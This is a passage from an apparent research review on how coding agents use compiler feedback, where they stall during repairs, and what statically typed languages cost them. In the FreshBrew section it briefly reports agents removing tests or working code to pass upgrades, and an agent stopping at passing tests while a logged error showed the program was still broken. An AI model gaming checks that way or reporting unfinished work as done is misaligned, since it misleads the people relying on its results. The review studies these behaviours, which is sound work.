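Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. A model that saw its failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when it started afresh. The loss shrank as the models' first attempts improved, and at 7 billion parameters the two conditions did not differ significantly. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) also used short Python problems and found that repair did at least as well as fresh attempts for three of its four models. Both studies used test failures, which may help a model less than a compile error that gives a line and a type.

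In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) extended FeedbackEval, a Python benchmark that compares kinds of feedback, to 50 Java tasks. GPT-4o-mini inserted a compile error into a correct solution to each task, and the same model then had one chance to repair it. It repaired 47 of the 50 programs when given the message from javac, 46 when told only "The code is wrong. Please fix it.", and 39 when given advice that GPT-4o-mini had written in the style of a human expert.

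Each condition had one attempt, so the number of attempts cannot explain the results. But 92% of the inserted errors were syntax errors, which a model can often spot by rereading the code, and the model that repaired them had also created them. This small, exploratory experiment suggests that the text of the message adds little when the mistake is easy to see, but it provides almost no evidence about type errors that involve several files. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) reports a related result for agents that act by writing programs. Guided retries recovered 85.3% of failures, compared with 68.3% for fresh attempts, but guidance meant for a different kind of failure worked just as well, at 86.1%.

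The lint study gives better evidence that feedback helps on harder programs. Fakorede and colleagues compared their repair loop with five independent attempts. The repair loop solved more of the checks, by 18.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.9 for Gemini and 13.2 for Qwen, but only 0.9 for Kimi. Both conditions allowed five calls to the model, so the number of attempts cannot explain the difference. The researchers caution that the two conditions also used different sampling temperatures (the setting that controls how much a model varies its answers), and the repair loop supplied test failures as well as compile errors.

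The text of a diagnostic probably matters most when it contains something the model does not know. With Exercism's messages, the model solved no more Idris exercises in five rounds than in one, so extra attempts alone were not enough there. It solved many more with local compile errors, although that condition also had more rounds and included failed tests. Similarly, if a function in one of the changed Rust libraries now takes three arguments and the model remembers two, fresh attempts will tend to repeat the mistake, whereas the compiler reports the right number. When the model knows the language and library well, there is much less reason to think that the messages, rather than the extra attempts, produced the improvement.

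It is harder to rule out that the extra tokens explain the improvement. In the Rust study, feedback added an average of 233 seconds to each output, making the whole process nearly four times as long. A model without feedback might have used that time to reason further or write several candidates. Results from the Python studies differ on whether feedback uses fewer tokens than retrying without it. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, repair used 11–54% fewer tokens than five fresh attempts, while the smallest model in Verma's study used about twice as many tokens with test output as with blind retries. Nobody seems to have compared full diagnostics with the pass/fail verdict alone, using equal numbers of tokens, on repository tasks in Java, TypeScript or Rust.

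## When do agents get stuck repairing compile errors?

Agents most clearly get stuck when a diagnostic rejects their code without showing what would be correct. They also get stuck when the fix belongs in another file, when each fix moves the error elsewhere, and when they lose track of the compiler's output. The best-documented cases involve small or older models, and stronger models resolve many of them with the same feedback.

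### Telling a stall from a slow repair

A repair has stalled when the agent keeps working but the compiler's output stops improving. The same diagnostic may come back after every edit, the agent may resubmit code that the compiler has already rejected, or two errors may alternate because fixing each one brings back the other. The error count is a less reliable sign of a stall, since fixing an early failure can expose later ones.

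A repair can take many turns without being stuck. An agent that changes a function and then updates its callers one file at a time may keep seeing the same kind of error while making steady progress. Du and colleagues give a related example, in which an agent uses a function before adding its declaration. The error persists until the agent adds the declaration, and trying to fix it sooner could interfere with that edit.

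*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that the researchers never saw the agent recover from the error. Likewise, a stall shows only that the agent stayed stuck within a particular budget. A different prompt or a fresh start might have ended it.

### What successful repairs cost

Du and colleagues measured the cost of repairs that worked. They defined a repair window as the stretch from the edit that breaks a file to the point where the file compiles again, and looked for such windows in their agents' work on C, C++ and TypeScript issues:

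| Model | Tokens per window | Time per window | Share of tokens | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 11,500 | 160 s | 26.5% | 26.7% |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 5,200 | 207 s | 15.3% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,900 | 93 s | 14.6% | 16.7% |

The shares are of everything the agent used in attempts that contained at least one repair window. They are conservative because the researchers counted only turns that came after the agent had detected the error and that dealt directly with the broken file. The shares also exclude repairs that never succeeded, so what the agent used on stalled repairs would be additional.

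Over half of the fixes changed only one to five lines, and in 40–60% of the repairs, the changes within the agent's original edit were enough to make the file compile. A five-line change takes perhaps a hundred tokens to write, so the agents must have used most of their remaining tokens working out what to change or making edits that did not work.

In one window, Nemotron 3 120B made an edit that stopped the C file `ffi.c` from compiling. It then read the file, reasoned about it and edited it several times before the file compiled again. The repair took about 8,500 tokens and 300 seconds, both well above the model's average. Partway through, the repair would have been hard to tell from a stall.

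### Errors that need knowledge the message lacks

*Porting Declarative UI to HarmonyOS* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of stalled repairs. HarmonyOS is Huawei's operating system, and its apps use ArkTS, a stricter relative of TypeScript. The researchers asked models to translate 100 Android screens written in Kotlin and 100 iOS screens written in Swift into ArkTS. After each failed build, the model received the compiler's messages and its current file, then rewrote the whole file, up to five times.

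Qwen3.6-27B is a small open-weight model, and none of its first translations compiled. After five rounds of repair, 20 of the Kotlin screens and 6 of the Swift screens compiled. Much of the progress came in the first round, when the average number of errors in a translated Kotlin file fell from 58.3 to 11.6. Most of the initial errors in these files were duplicate declarations. For example, one file defined a class called `Color`, which clashed with a built-in name. Fixing such errors required no knowledge of ArkTS, because the model could delete the line that the compiler pointed to.

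The repairs then stalled, as the share of errors surviving each round rose from 80% to 91% and the number of fixes per round fell from 370 to 31. By the fifth round, the model returned about half of the files unchanged. In 73–85% of files, the error count rose in at least one round, because rewriting a whole file could bring back mistakes the model had already fixed. Five more rounds fixed only 3 of the 80 remaining Kotlin screens and 1 of the 94 Swift screens.

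Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model was limited by its knowledge rather than by the number of repair attempts. Many of the remaining errors involved things that do not exist in ArkTS, such as `FontWeight.SemiBold`. The compiler reports that `FontWeight` has no such member, but the model still has to supply one that exists. Another group of errors came from icons and other resources missing from the target project. These errors increased during repair, from 94 to 144 in the Kotlin translations, even though the total number of errors fell.

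The researchers then supplied some of the missing knowledge. With a screenshot of the original screen and the repair loop, the model had reached 26% on Kotlin and 13% on Swift. Adding a worked example of correct ArkTS raised these figures to 47% and 43%, and a code skeleton built from checked ArkTS fragments raised them to 70% and 64%. With all this help but no repair loop, the model reached only 32% and 23%. Compiler feedback had done little on its own, but it added about 40 percentage points once the model had a reasonable starting point. The skeleton also cut the number of errors the model started with, from 58.3 to 4.8 per Kotlin file, so knowledge of ArkTS may not explain the whole gain.

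The claim about attempts is weaker because Zheng and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. If the model returns its file unchanged, the compiler returns the same messages and the next round starts from the same place, so rounds six to ten could hardly have helped such files. Liu and colleagues avoided a temperature of zero in AdaTrans, their tool for translating C into Rust, because it often makes models repeat themselves. Zheng and colleagues also turned off the model's reasoning mode, and their repair loop had no way to look up documentation.

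These settings cannot be the whole explanation, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 26% to 85% on the Kotlin screens in the same loop. But the study tested only more rounds of the same kind, not whether Qwen would have done better with several fresh starts or with permission to search the ArkTS documentation.

### Errors that move when the agent fixes them

One mistake in a program's design can produce many diagnostics, and an agent that treats each as a separate problem can go round in circles. Liu and colleagues traced an example in which AdaTrans, using GPT-4o mini, translated a contest solution that counts certain arrangements of digits. The C program kept its tables in global variables, and the first Rust version copied that design. Rust does not convert between number types automatically, so it rejected a multiplication of an `i64` (a signed integer) by a `usize` (the unsigned type that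 Rust uses for sizes and positions). The repair then went as follows:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Does not compile: cannot multiply `i64` by `usize` |
| 3 | Compiles, then crashes on a subtraction |
| 4 | Compiles but gives a wrong answer |
| 5–8 | Does not compile: the model has switched to `isize`, another signed type, which cannot be multiplied by `usize` either |
| 9 | Fresh translation from C, with a new type mismatch |
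| 10–12 | Small edits fail to remove the mismatch |
| 13 | Second fresh translation, without global variables, but with two kinds of array that do not match |
| 14 | Passes all the tests |

Changing one signed type to another could not help, because the multiplication still mixed signed and unsigned numbers. The working version passed the tables to the function as arguments with consistent types. The model found this design only after AdaTrans had discarded its draft twice, which the tool does when the same broad category of failure occurs more than three times in a row. Starting afresh would probably not have been enough on its own. GPT-4o mini also made 200 independent translations of this problem, of which 42% compiled but none passed the tests.

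Across the 104 problems, the chance of success within the next five rounds was 51.0% when a category of failure first appeared. It was 37.5% at the third occurrence in a row, 9.1% at the fourth and zero at the fifth, though the last two figures rest on only 11 and 7 observations. The decline doesn't show that repetition causes failure, because harder problems are more likely to reach a fourth failure in a row. The categories are also broad, and one covers programs that compile but fail their tests, so the figures describe stalled repairs in general rather than compile errors alone.

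An experiment with the restart rule gives better evidence. AdaTrans solved 67.3% of the problems in one run without restarts and averaged 81.1% over three runs with them. Restarting as soon as an error category repeated lowered the result to 73.1%, probably because this interrupted repairs that were still making progress. The benefit of restarting fits Verma's finding that small models often return a failed program almost unchanged when it is in their context.

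### Fixes that belong in another file

A compiler reports where code breaks a rule, but the mistake may be elsewhere. In *ComBench*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 errors that had broken the automated builds of four large C and C++ projects: OpenSSL, Bitcoin, RocksDB and LLVM. For each error, they gave 12 models the compiler's output, the failing file and the files the developers had changed to fix it, and each model had one chance to write a patch.

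GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all failed to fix the same 34 errors, few of which needed only a one-line change. In some cases, a function had changed and its declaration, definition and callers no longer agreed. In others, the obvious fix would have used a private class member. Some errors involved C++ templates, where the types in use depend on code included from elsewhere. Others were chains of errors that the model had to fix together across several files. The models already had the relevant files, but they still had to make several changes that were consistent with each other.

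GPT-5's patches compiled for 146 of the 200 errors, but the researchers judged that only 82 preserved the intended behavior. In OpenSSL, for example, the code referred to an error constant that did not exist. GPT-5 replaced it with a nearby constant for a general internal error, so the program would have sent a misleading alert to the other side of the connection. The developers had instead rewritten the error handling to send the correct alert. An agent working in a loop could have stopped at GPT-5's patch because it compiled.

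### How Java upgrades fail and recover

When a Java project is upgraded, a compile error and its fix are often in different files. The compiler may reject a line of source code because a library is too old for the new version of Java, and the fix is to change the library's version number in `pom.xml`, the file that lists the project's libraries for the build tool Maven. The newer library may have renamed functions, which causes more errors in the source code.

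*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 228 projects that built with Java 8 but not with Java 17. The agents could edit files, search the web and run the full build and tests, for up to 100 steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model in the study, got 79.8% of the projects to compile and 63.2% to pass their tests. Its overall success rate was 52.3%, because *FreshBrew* also rejected upgrades that reduced test coverage by more than five percentage points, a sign that the agent had removed tests or working code.

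Successful upgrades took a median of 17 steps with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 13 with GPT-4.1 and about 5 with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 upgraded only 10.7% of the projects, and these were probably among the easiest, so it probably would not need fewer steps than the other models on the same projects.

May and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify why the other upgrades failed, based on the last ten steps of each run, and agreed with 19 of the 20 classifications they checked. Over 70% of DeepSeek-V3's failures were behavioral, meaning the agent repeated itself, invented commands or made unproductive edits. These behaviors are counted together, so the share of true loops must be lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 failed more often because they could not handle changes in Java itself or conflicts between libraries.

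In one run, an agent using o3-mini cleared every compile error by updating the libraries in `pom.xml`, but the program was still broken. When the tests ran, the application could not find the component that tracks order shipments. The application caught and logged the error, so the test passed, and the agent stopped without acting on the log.

More steps do help with some upgrades. *MigrationBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a shell, an editor and up to 80 turns to upgrade 300 relatively difficult projects. The model got 71.7% of them to build and pass their tests on Java 17. A harder goal was to move every common library to its latest major version. The basic agent, which wasn't told about this goal, met it for 15.3% of the projects, and the best setup met it for 53.3%. Success on the harder goal rose as the agents made more model calls, so a larger budget let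 them finish repairs on some projects that they would otherwise have left incomplete.

The harder goal also required facts that compile errors don't contain. Some library versions came out after the model's training data ended, so the researchers gave one agent a tool for looking up current version numbers. In another setup, an ordinary program updated all the version numbers first, and the agent then repaired whatever broke. This worked about as well, with 11% fewer model calls.

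Two newer studies describe failures that look less like loops. *ScarfBench* (2026), which covers moving Java applications from one framework to another, found that agents often kept references to old modules, left imports unresolved, or omitted necessary build settings. *Update from Hell* (2026) examined 1,262 failed attempts to upgrade a library, in Java and other settings. It labeled 36.5% of them as unfinished migrations and 28.6% as cases where the agent misjudged the cause of the problem, and an attempt could have more than one label.

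All of MigrationBench's trajectories on the 300 projects are public, but nobody seems to have used them to count how often the same compile error returns. Until someone does, the evidence on Java shows agents' final results more clearly than the steps that led to them.

### Output the agent loses track of

In the Proton Mail trajectory from *Opera*, described earlier, the agent fixed one of two type errors and then moved on to something else. The compiler first printed the second error at turn 37, but the agent didn't fix it until turn 46, when it acted on a note from the model monitoring its work.

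The project had 31 other type errors in files the agent was not working on. The agent filtered them out on its final check, but an agent reading the full list could easily miss the one line that matters. The monitor's note also explained how to fix the error, so the case does not show that a reminder alone would have been enough.

In another trajectory from the same study, the agent got stuck in a loop for a simpler reason. It was searching a Go project with an option that its search tool did not support. The tool had printed an error about this once, but the agent's commands discarded error messages, so eight searches in a row returned nothing. When the monitor suggested a different command, the agent found the code on its next turn. An agent that discards a compiler's error output could get stuck the same way.

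Correcting an agent's reading of an error does not usually seem to be enough. When the monitor's first note in a run was about misread output, results were better than expected for Qwen3.5-9B but slightly worse for the other three models. When the first note asked for a specific change to the code, results improved for all four. *Wink* (2026), which studied interventions in misbehaving coding agents more generally, found that the most common kind of recovery was breaking an infinite loop, at 39% of those reviewed. Among the agents that did not recover, 37% had ignored the instructions meant to correct them.

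### Which stalls a stronger model escapes

Stronger models do best on errors when they already have part of the knowledge needed to fix them. Most of the stronger models in the HarmonyOS study also wrote code that usually failed to compile at first. On the first attempt, only 29% of GPT-5.5's Kotlin screens and 26% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's compiled. But after up to five rounds of compiler feedback, three agents running GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 98–100% of the screens to compile. A model that roughly knows ArkTS can respond to "this name does not exist" by trying a similar name, whereas Qwen kept returning the same one. GLM-5.2 fell in between, at 55% on Kotlin and 68% on Swift.

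A stronger model can also fix errors that span several files, though less completely. Li and colleagues ran two of their models again as agents, giving them only the error log and up to 100 steps to explore the project. Claude Sonnet 4 got 131 of the 200 builds to compile and left 69 broken, compared with 114 successes when it was given the right files but only one attempt. Qwen3-32B did slightly worse as an agent, with 74 successes compared with 80.

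A better model helps less when the missing fact is newer than its training data, as with the library versions in MigrationBench. In that case, the agent needs a way to look the fact up. A model's strength also cannot explain why it solves a task in one setup and fails the same task in another. In *Update from Hell*, GPT-5.5 had such mixed results on 37 of the 65 Java tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 had them on 32. Those failures must have come from the setup or from chance.

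Current frontier models still fail to complete some repairs. In the study by Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, roughly 7% of Claude Opus 4.8's Rust programs failed to compile even after feedback. Du and colleagues expect frontier models to use more computation on each repair than the models they tested, but they did not measure this. The few errors that frontier models don't fix quickly may also be the ones they are most likely to get stuck on.

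## Do agents pay more to work in statically typed languages?

Using an agent on a small program usually costs more in Java, Rust or TypeScript than in Python or JavaScript. The increase is typically between 16% and 60%, and type checking seems to cause only part of it. For real issues in large codebases, the evidence is too mixed to show whether static types raise or lower the total cost.

### The same problems in four languages

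Wu and colleagues made the most careful comparison, using the 2,000 trajectories from their study of contest problems. The programs only read and write text, so the same tests work in every language. The agent could see all the tests and run them with one command, and it had up to 40 turns and ten minutes for each problem.

A hard problem takes more tokens in any language, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that gives each problem its own baseline:

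log(output tokens) = baseline for the problem + effect of the language

Output tokens are the tokens the model writes, including its reasoning. Python's effect is set at zero, so converting another language's effect back from logarithms gives the ratio of its output tokens to Python's. A ratio of 1.36 means 36% more output tokens than Python on the same problem.

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml | Problems solved, of 100 (Python, Java, Rust, OCaml) |
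|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 | 84, 82, 86, 62 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 | 84, 79, 84, 77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 100, 97, 97, 99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 100, 99, 98, 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 92, 96, 96, 95 |

Gemma's token ratios for Java and Rust are so close to 1 that the differences could be due to chance. The other four models used 18–34% more tokens in Java and 16–57% more in Rust. Success rates were mostly similar across languages, so the extra tokens didn't bring better results. The main exception is Gemma in OCaml, which used more tokens and solved far fewer problems.

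These ratios describe a typical problem, but totals can look quite different because a few very long runs use a large share of the tokens. Including tokens from failed runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about 6,100 output tokens for each problem it solved in Python, 4,800 in Java and 4,500 in Rust. Gemma also used fewer tokens per solved problem in Rust than in Python, as did Qwen, though only very slightly. One possible reason is that Python programs run slowly, so an agent may need a more efficient algorithm to finish within the time limit. Nearly all of Sonnet's attempts to optimize its programs were in Python. With only 100 problems, though, a handful of long runs could change these totals.

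### Where the extra tokens go

Failed compilation explains much of the extra work in OCaml but much less of it in Java and Rust. When Gemma wrote OCaml, 92% of its failed intermediate programs had compile errors. On 71% of the OCaml problems, it spent some time stuck, rewriting its program without changing any test result. This happened on only 19% of the Java problems and 15% of both the Rust and Python problems. Qwen showed the same pattern.

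GPT-5.5 hardly had to repair its Java and Rust programs. Wu and colleagues labeled each stretch of work between two versions of a program by purpose. Writing the main solution accounted for 97% of GPT-5.5's output tokens in Java and 95% in Rust, while bug fixes took less than 1% in each. Sonnet used more of its tokens on fixing and debugging in Rust (17%) than in Python (8%), but those labels also cover work on programs that compiled but gave wrong answers.

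Longer source code is a better explanation for GPT-5.5. Across the three open-weight models, the median final program was 190 tokens long in Python, 276 in Java and 303 in Rust. GPT-5.5's median run used only 643 output tokens in Python, 890 in Java and 834 in Rust. If its programs grew by about as much as the other models' did, the extra length would explain roughly a third of the difference in Java and over half in Rust. In OCaml, the open-weight models' final programs were only about 80 tokens longer than in Python, while the median run used over 4,000 more tokens, so program length explains very little of the difference.

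Agents also used Python to work out solutions they would submit in another language. GPT-5.5 did this on 18% of the Java problems, 19% of the Rust problems and 27% of the OCaml problems. On one hard problem, GLM-5.2 spent 11 turns in Python checking mathematical patterns against a brute-force program, then wrote a Rust solution that worked immediately. Sonnet spent 23 turns in Python on the same problem before writing an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests at the first attempt. Some of this exploration would have been necessary in any language. But prototyping also lets an agent settle the algorithm before it has to satisfy an unfamiliar compiler, and counts of compile errors don't include this work.

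Some of the extra tokens came after the program already worked. Gemma typically wrote another 7,300 tokens after its first correct Rust program, compared with 3,600 after its first correct Python program. Much of that output was cosmetic changes and needless optimization.

Training data probably explains part of the pattern. The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, has around 200 GB each of Python and Java, 12 GB of Rust and even less OCaml. Commercial training sets may have similar proportions. A shortage of training data fits the high token use in OCaml, but it can't explain why four models used more tokens in Java than in Python. Java's extra tokens more likely come from its longer programs and any repairs needed to make them compile.

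### One small program in 15 setups

For *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Yusuke Endoh measured how long Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took to write a simplified version of the version-control tool Git, and how much it cost in dollars. He ran the tests in March 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent first built four commands in an empty directory, then added four more in a new run. Endoh repeated both stages 20 times in each of 15 setups, for 600 runs in total. Ruby was the cheapest, and Endoh asks readers to bear in mind that he helps develop it.

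| Setup | Average cost, both stages | Time, new program | Time, added features | Final lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | $0.38 | 32.9 s | 41.8 s | 235 |
| JavaScript | $0.39 | 36.0 s | 45.1 s | 248 |
| Java | $0.50 | 64.3 s | 51.2 s | 303 |
| Rust | $0.54 | 53.6 s | 60.1 s | 303 |
| Python with strict mypy | $0.57 | 52.7 s | 72.6 s | 326 |
| TypeScript | $0.62 | 69.9 s | 63.1 s | 310 |

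Working in TypeScript cost 59% more than working in JavaScript, although TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with types. Only three of the 600 runs failed their tests, two in Rust and one in Haskell, which is also statically typed. Three failures are too few to show that types made the task harder.

Endoh's results only partly support his conclusion that dynamically typed languages are faster and cheaper. Perl ($0.55), Lua ($0.58) and Scheme ($0.60) are dynamically typed but cost more than Java or Rust. The three cheapest languages (Ruby, Python and JavaScript) are dynamically typed, but they are also popular, concise and easy to start using.

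Project setup explains some of the difference. The agent could put a whole Python or JavaScript program in one file, while some other languages also needed configuration files. Java took nearly twice as long as Python to build the new program but only 22% longer to add features. TypeScript took 94% longer than JavaScript to build the program and 40% longer to add features. An agent working in an established codebase seldom has to set up a project, so the results for adding features are probably the better guide to everyday work.

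### Adding a type checker to Python

The effect of type checking is easier to see when the language stays the same. Java and Python differ in syntax, libraries, speed, setup and training data, any of which could affect an agent's cost. Endoh ran Python with and without mypy, a type checker, which kept nearly all of these the same. In the mypy runs, the agent had to annotate its code with types and satisfy the checker's strict mode.

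This made the agent 1.6 times slower on the new program and 1.7 times slower on the added features. The average cost rose by half, from $0.38 to $0.57. Unlike the differences for Java and TypeScript, this one did not shrink in the second stage, so project setup is unlikely to be the cause.

The comparison still combines the work of annotating code with the work of checking and fixing it. The annotated programs were 39% longer, and writing the annotations takes tokens even if the checker never finds a mistake. The agent also took about 21 turns over the two stages instead of 13. Some of the extra turns would have been needed just to run mypy, and the agent may have used others to fix the errors mypy found. Separating the two kinds of work would take a third set of runs, in which the agent annotates its code but doesn't check it.

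Endoh made the same comparison in Ruby, using the type checker Steep, and found a much larger slowdown. The agent was 3.2 times slower on the new program and 2.0 times slower on the added features. He suggests that the model is less familiar with Steep than with mypy. If so, the slowdown from type checking depends heavily on the model's familiarity with the tool. Agents' training data includes a great deal of TypeScript, so neither result is a reliable estimate of how much TypeScript's type checker slows them down.

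### Errors that become later repairs

A type check could make up for the work it adds by catching mistakes that would otherwise need fixing later. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) looked for such fixes in a large codebase at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. The code had TypeScript front ends and Python back ends. One developer, the first author, worked on it for 28 days with Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, then another 28 with OpenCode and compressed versions of GLM-5.1 and 5.2 running on company hardware.

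Their measure is the Fix Commit Ratio:

Fix Commit Ratio = (fix commits ÷ all commits) × 100%

A fix commit is one whose message contains "fix", "bug", "issue", "patch" or "correct". The researchers assigned each commit to the main language of the files it changed.

| Models | TypeScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 46 of 95 (48.4%) |
| GLM-5.1 and 5.2 | 50 of 79 (63.3%) | 198 of 228 (86.8%) |

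Python had the higher ratio in both periods. Peng and colleagues suggest that TypeScript's compiler reported mistakes while the agent was still working, whereas similar mistakes in Python tended to appear only when the program or its tests ran.

They report that the difference between the languages was not statistically significant in either period. That is clearly true of the Claude period but less clear for the GLM period, where a simple test puts the difference at about 4.6 standard errors. That is far more than chance would normally produce if the commits were independent, but they were not. About 70% of the commits in that period belonged to runs of three or more fixes in a row, so one troublesome feature could add many fixes to the Python total.

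Even if the difference is real, type checking may not be the cause. The company's automatic checks ran mypy on the Python code, so this was not a comparison between checked and unchecked code. Back-end work may also need more repairs than front-end work.

The kinds of repair also suggest another cause. In the GLM period, Peng and colleagues classed 20 fix commits as repairs of syntax or type errors and 29 as repairs of misused packages or interfaces. Even if all 49 were in Python and better type checking would have prevented every one, fixes would still make up 83% of the remaining Python commits, well above the figure for TypeScript. This estimate relies on a crude classification, since the researchers sorted commits by keywords and counted the rest as logic errors.

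A lower Fix Commit Ratio also doesn't mean the work cost less. If an agent corrects a type error before committing its code, the repair uses tokens but leaves no fix commit. The study has no token counts by language, so it can't show whether catching errors early saved money.

### Resolve rates on real issues

Researchers can't compare languages on real issues as directly as on contest problems, because each issue belongs to a project in one language. They can only compare resolve rates across different sets of issues. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) give recent figures for SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of 300 issues in nine languages. They fine-tuned Ling-3.0-flash-base, an open-weight model with 124 billion parameters, ran it in the OpenHands harness, and averaged the results over three training runs.

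| Language | Tasks | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 43 | 75.2% |
| Java | 43 | 72.9% |
| PHP | 43 | 72.1% |
| JavaScript | 31 | 71.0% |
| C++ | 12 | 69.4% |
| C | 30 | 68.9% |
| Ruby | 44 | 64.4% |
| TypeScript | 12 | 61.1% |
| Go | 42 | 37.3% |
| All | 300 | 65.7% |

The model did best in Rust and Java, so strict compilers don't prevent an agent from resolving issues. But the figures don't show that static types help. The model resolved about 64% of tasks in the statically typed languages, compared with 69% in JavaScript, PHP and Ruby. Excluding Go raises the statically typed rate to 71%. TypeScript's figure is especially uncertain because it has only 12 tasks, so each one changes the rate by more than eight percentage points. The benchmark has no Python tasks.

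Other benchmarks rank the languages differently. In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), average resolve rates ranged from 12.7% in JavaScript to 37.1% in Java. In *LoLBench* (2026), which uses much longer development tasks, the best agent resolved 32.0% of the Python tasks. The best rates for Java, Go, Rust, and C and C++ were between 11.1% and 14.3%, and no agent resolved a TypeScript task. However, the share of target tests passed in *LoLBench* was higher for Rust (46.3%) than for Python (31.7%), so an agent may get much of a long Rust task right and still fail to resolve it.

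Task size is one likely reason for these conflicting results. Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) point out in *Longtail-SWE* that SWE-bench Multilingual favors small code changes because it requires clear descriptions and unambiguous tests. An agent that succeeds on small Rust changes may therefore not succeed on the larger tasks in Rust-SWE-bench.

A few projects can also determine a language's overall result. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) tested an agent on 128 Java tasks, 38 of which came from one project, the log-processing tool Logstash. The agent solved none of those 38, including 32 that no other agent in the comparison had solved. Some of its other Java failures involved missing test results, which did not happen in its Python runs.

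Older comparisons with Python have a further bias. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found that the test environments for SWE-bench Multilingual still contained the projects' later history, including the correct fixes. The software that built these environments removed such history only for Python projects. After the researchers removed it for the other languages, Claude Opus 4.7's resolve rate fell by 8.0 percentage points. Earlier results may therefore overstate how well agents performed in Java, Rust and TypeScript.

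The choice of model can matter more than any of these language differences. On the 202 tasks in *Longtail-SWE*, which cover 13 less common languages, Claude Opus 5.5 resolved 81.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol resolved 78.4%. Claude used an average of 4.5 million tokens per task, about 2.6 times as many as GPT. These totals include input tokens, so they aren't directly comparable with the output tokens in the contest study.

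### What a passing test leaves out

In the experiments on small programs, an agent's work was complete once the tests passed. This favors dynamically typed languages if the tests miss mistakes that a type checker would catch. A Python program can pass every test and still crash when a user reaches a line that the tests never ran. The agent in the mypy runs did extra work to rule out many such errors, but its test results were no better, because the plain Python programs also passed all their tests.

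Endoh accepts that untested parts of the programs may contain type errors. But he argues that type errors are among the easiest mistakes to find, and that an agent that often made them would probably make logic errors just as often. His programs were only a few hundred lines long, and he agrees that static types may be more useful in larger ones. In a larger program, a type check covers every call to a changed function, including any that the tests don't run.

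The extra cost may be small compared with the cost of a later repair. Mypy added $0.19 to the average cost of Endoh's program. Peng and colleagues estimate that each fix takes a developer 15 minutes at $35 an hour, or $8.75. On these figures, mypy would pay for itself if it prevented one such repair in every 46 programs. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from very different kinds of work. It also leaves out the developer's waiting time, which matters more to Endoh than the money. The type check added about 50 seconds over the two stages, and he argues that such delays break a developer's concentration when they recur throughout the day.

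## Can errors be caught while the code is still being written?

Researchers have caught compile errors mid-file in three ways. All three reduce compile failures, but they increase the number of working programs by less, and nobody seems to have shown that they help resolve significantly more real issues in large projects. Type-constrained decoding stops a model from writing a token (a word or part of a word) that would make a type error unavoidable. Generative compilation fills in the rest of an unfinished Rust program so that rustc can check it. Trellis checks an agent's edit as the model writes it and has the model rewrite the part that went wrong.

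An ordinary compiler is little use for this by itself because it rejects all unfinished code, even if only a closing brace is missing. A tool that gives feedback as the code is written has to work out whether the code so far could be completed in a way that compiles.

### Blocking tokens that lead to type errors

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding adds a check before the token joins the program. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built such a check for the type rules of TypeScript. It works like this:

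1. The software picks a token.
2. The checker tests whether the program so far, plus this token, could still grow into a program with correct types.
3. If it could, the token joins the program. If not, the software sets that token's probability to zero, rescales the others and picks again.

In one exercise, CodeLlama 34B had to write a function that tests whether a string contains a whole number. It had converted the string to a number called `num` and had written as far as `parseInt(num`. TypeScript requires the first argument of `parseInt` to be a string. Without the check, the model continued with `, 10)`, which does not compile because `num` is a number. With the check, it continued with `.toString()`, which converts `num` back to a string.

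Before allowing `.toString()` on a number, the checker has to establish that operations on a number can produce a string. It searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. One edge leads from `number` to the function `toString`, and calling that function leads to `string`. The search could run forever if it followed every edge, so the checker skips some very complex types and therefore blocks some valid code.

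Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models on two sets of short TypeScript exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from a description, the method cut compile errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. A perfect syntax check would have removed only 9.0% and 4.8%, respectively. The median time per program rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, although in the one case they examined closely, the first token the model picked at each step was acceptable more than 99% of the time.

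The number of correct programs rose by an average of only 3.5% when the models wrote from a description and 5.0% when they translated from Python. Most programs compiled without any help, which left little room for improvement. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, produced 17 programs with compile errors in 636 attempts on HumanEval. Fixing all of them could have raised its share of correct programs by at most 2.7 percentage points, and the share rose by 2.2 points, from 79.6% to 81.8%. The average gain was 37.0% when the models repaired programs that had already failed to compile.

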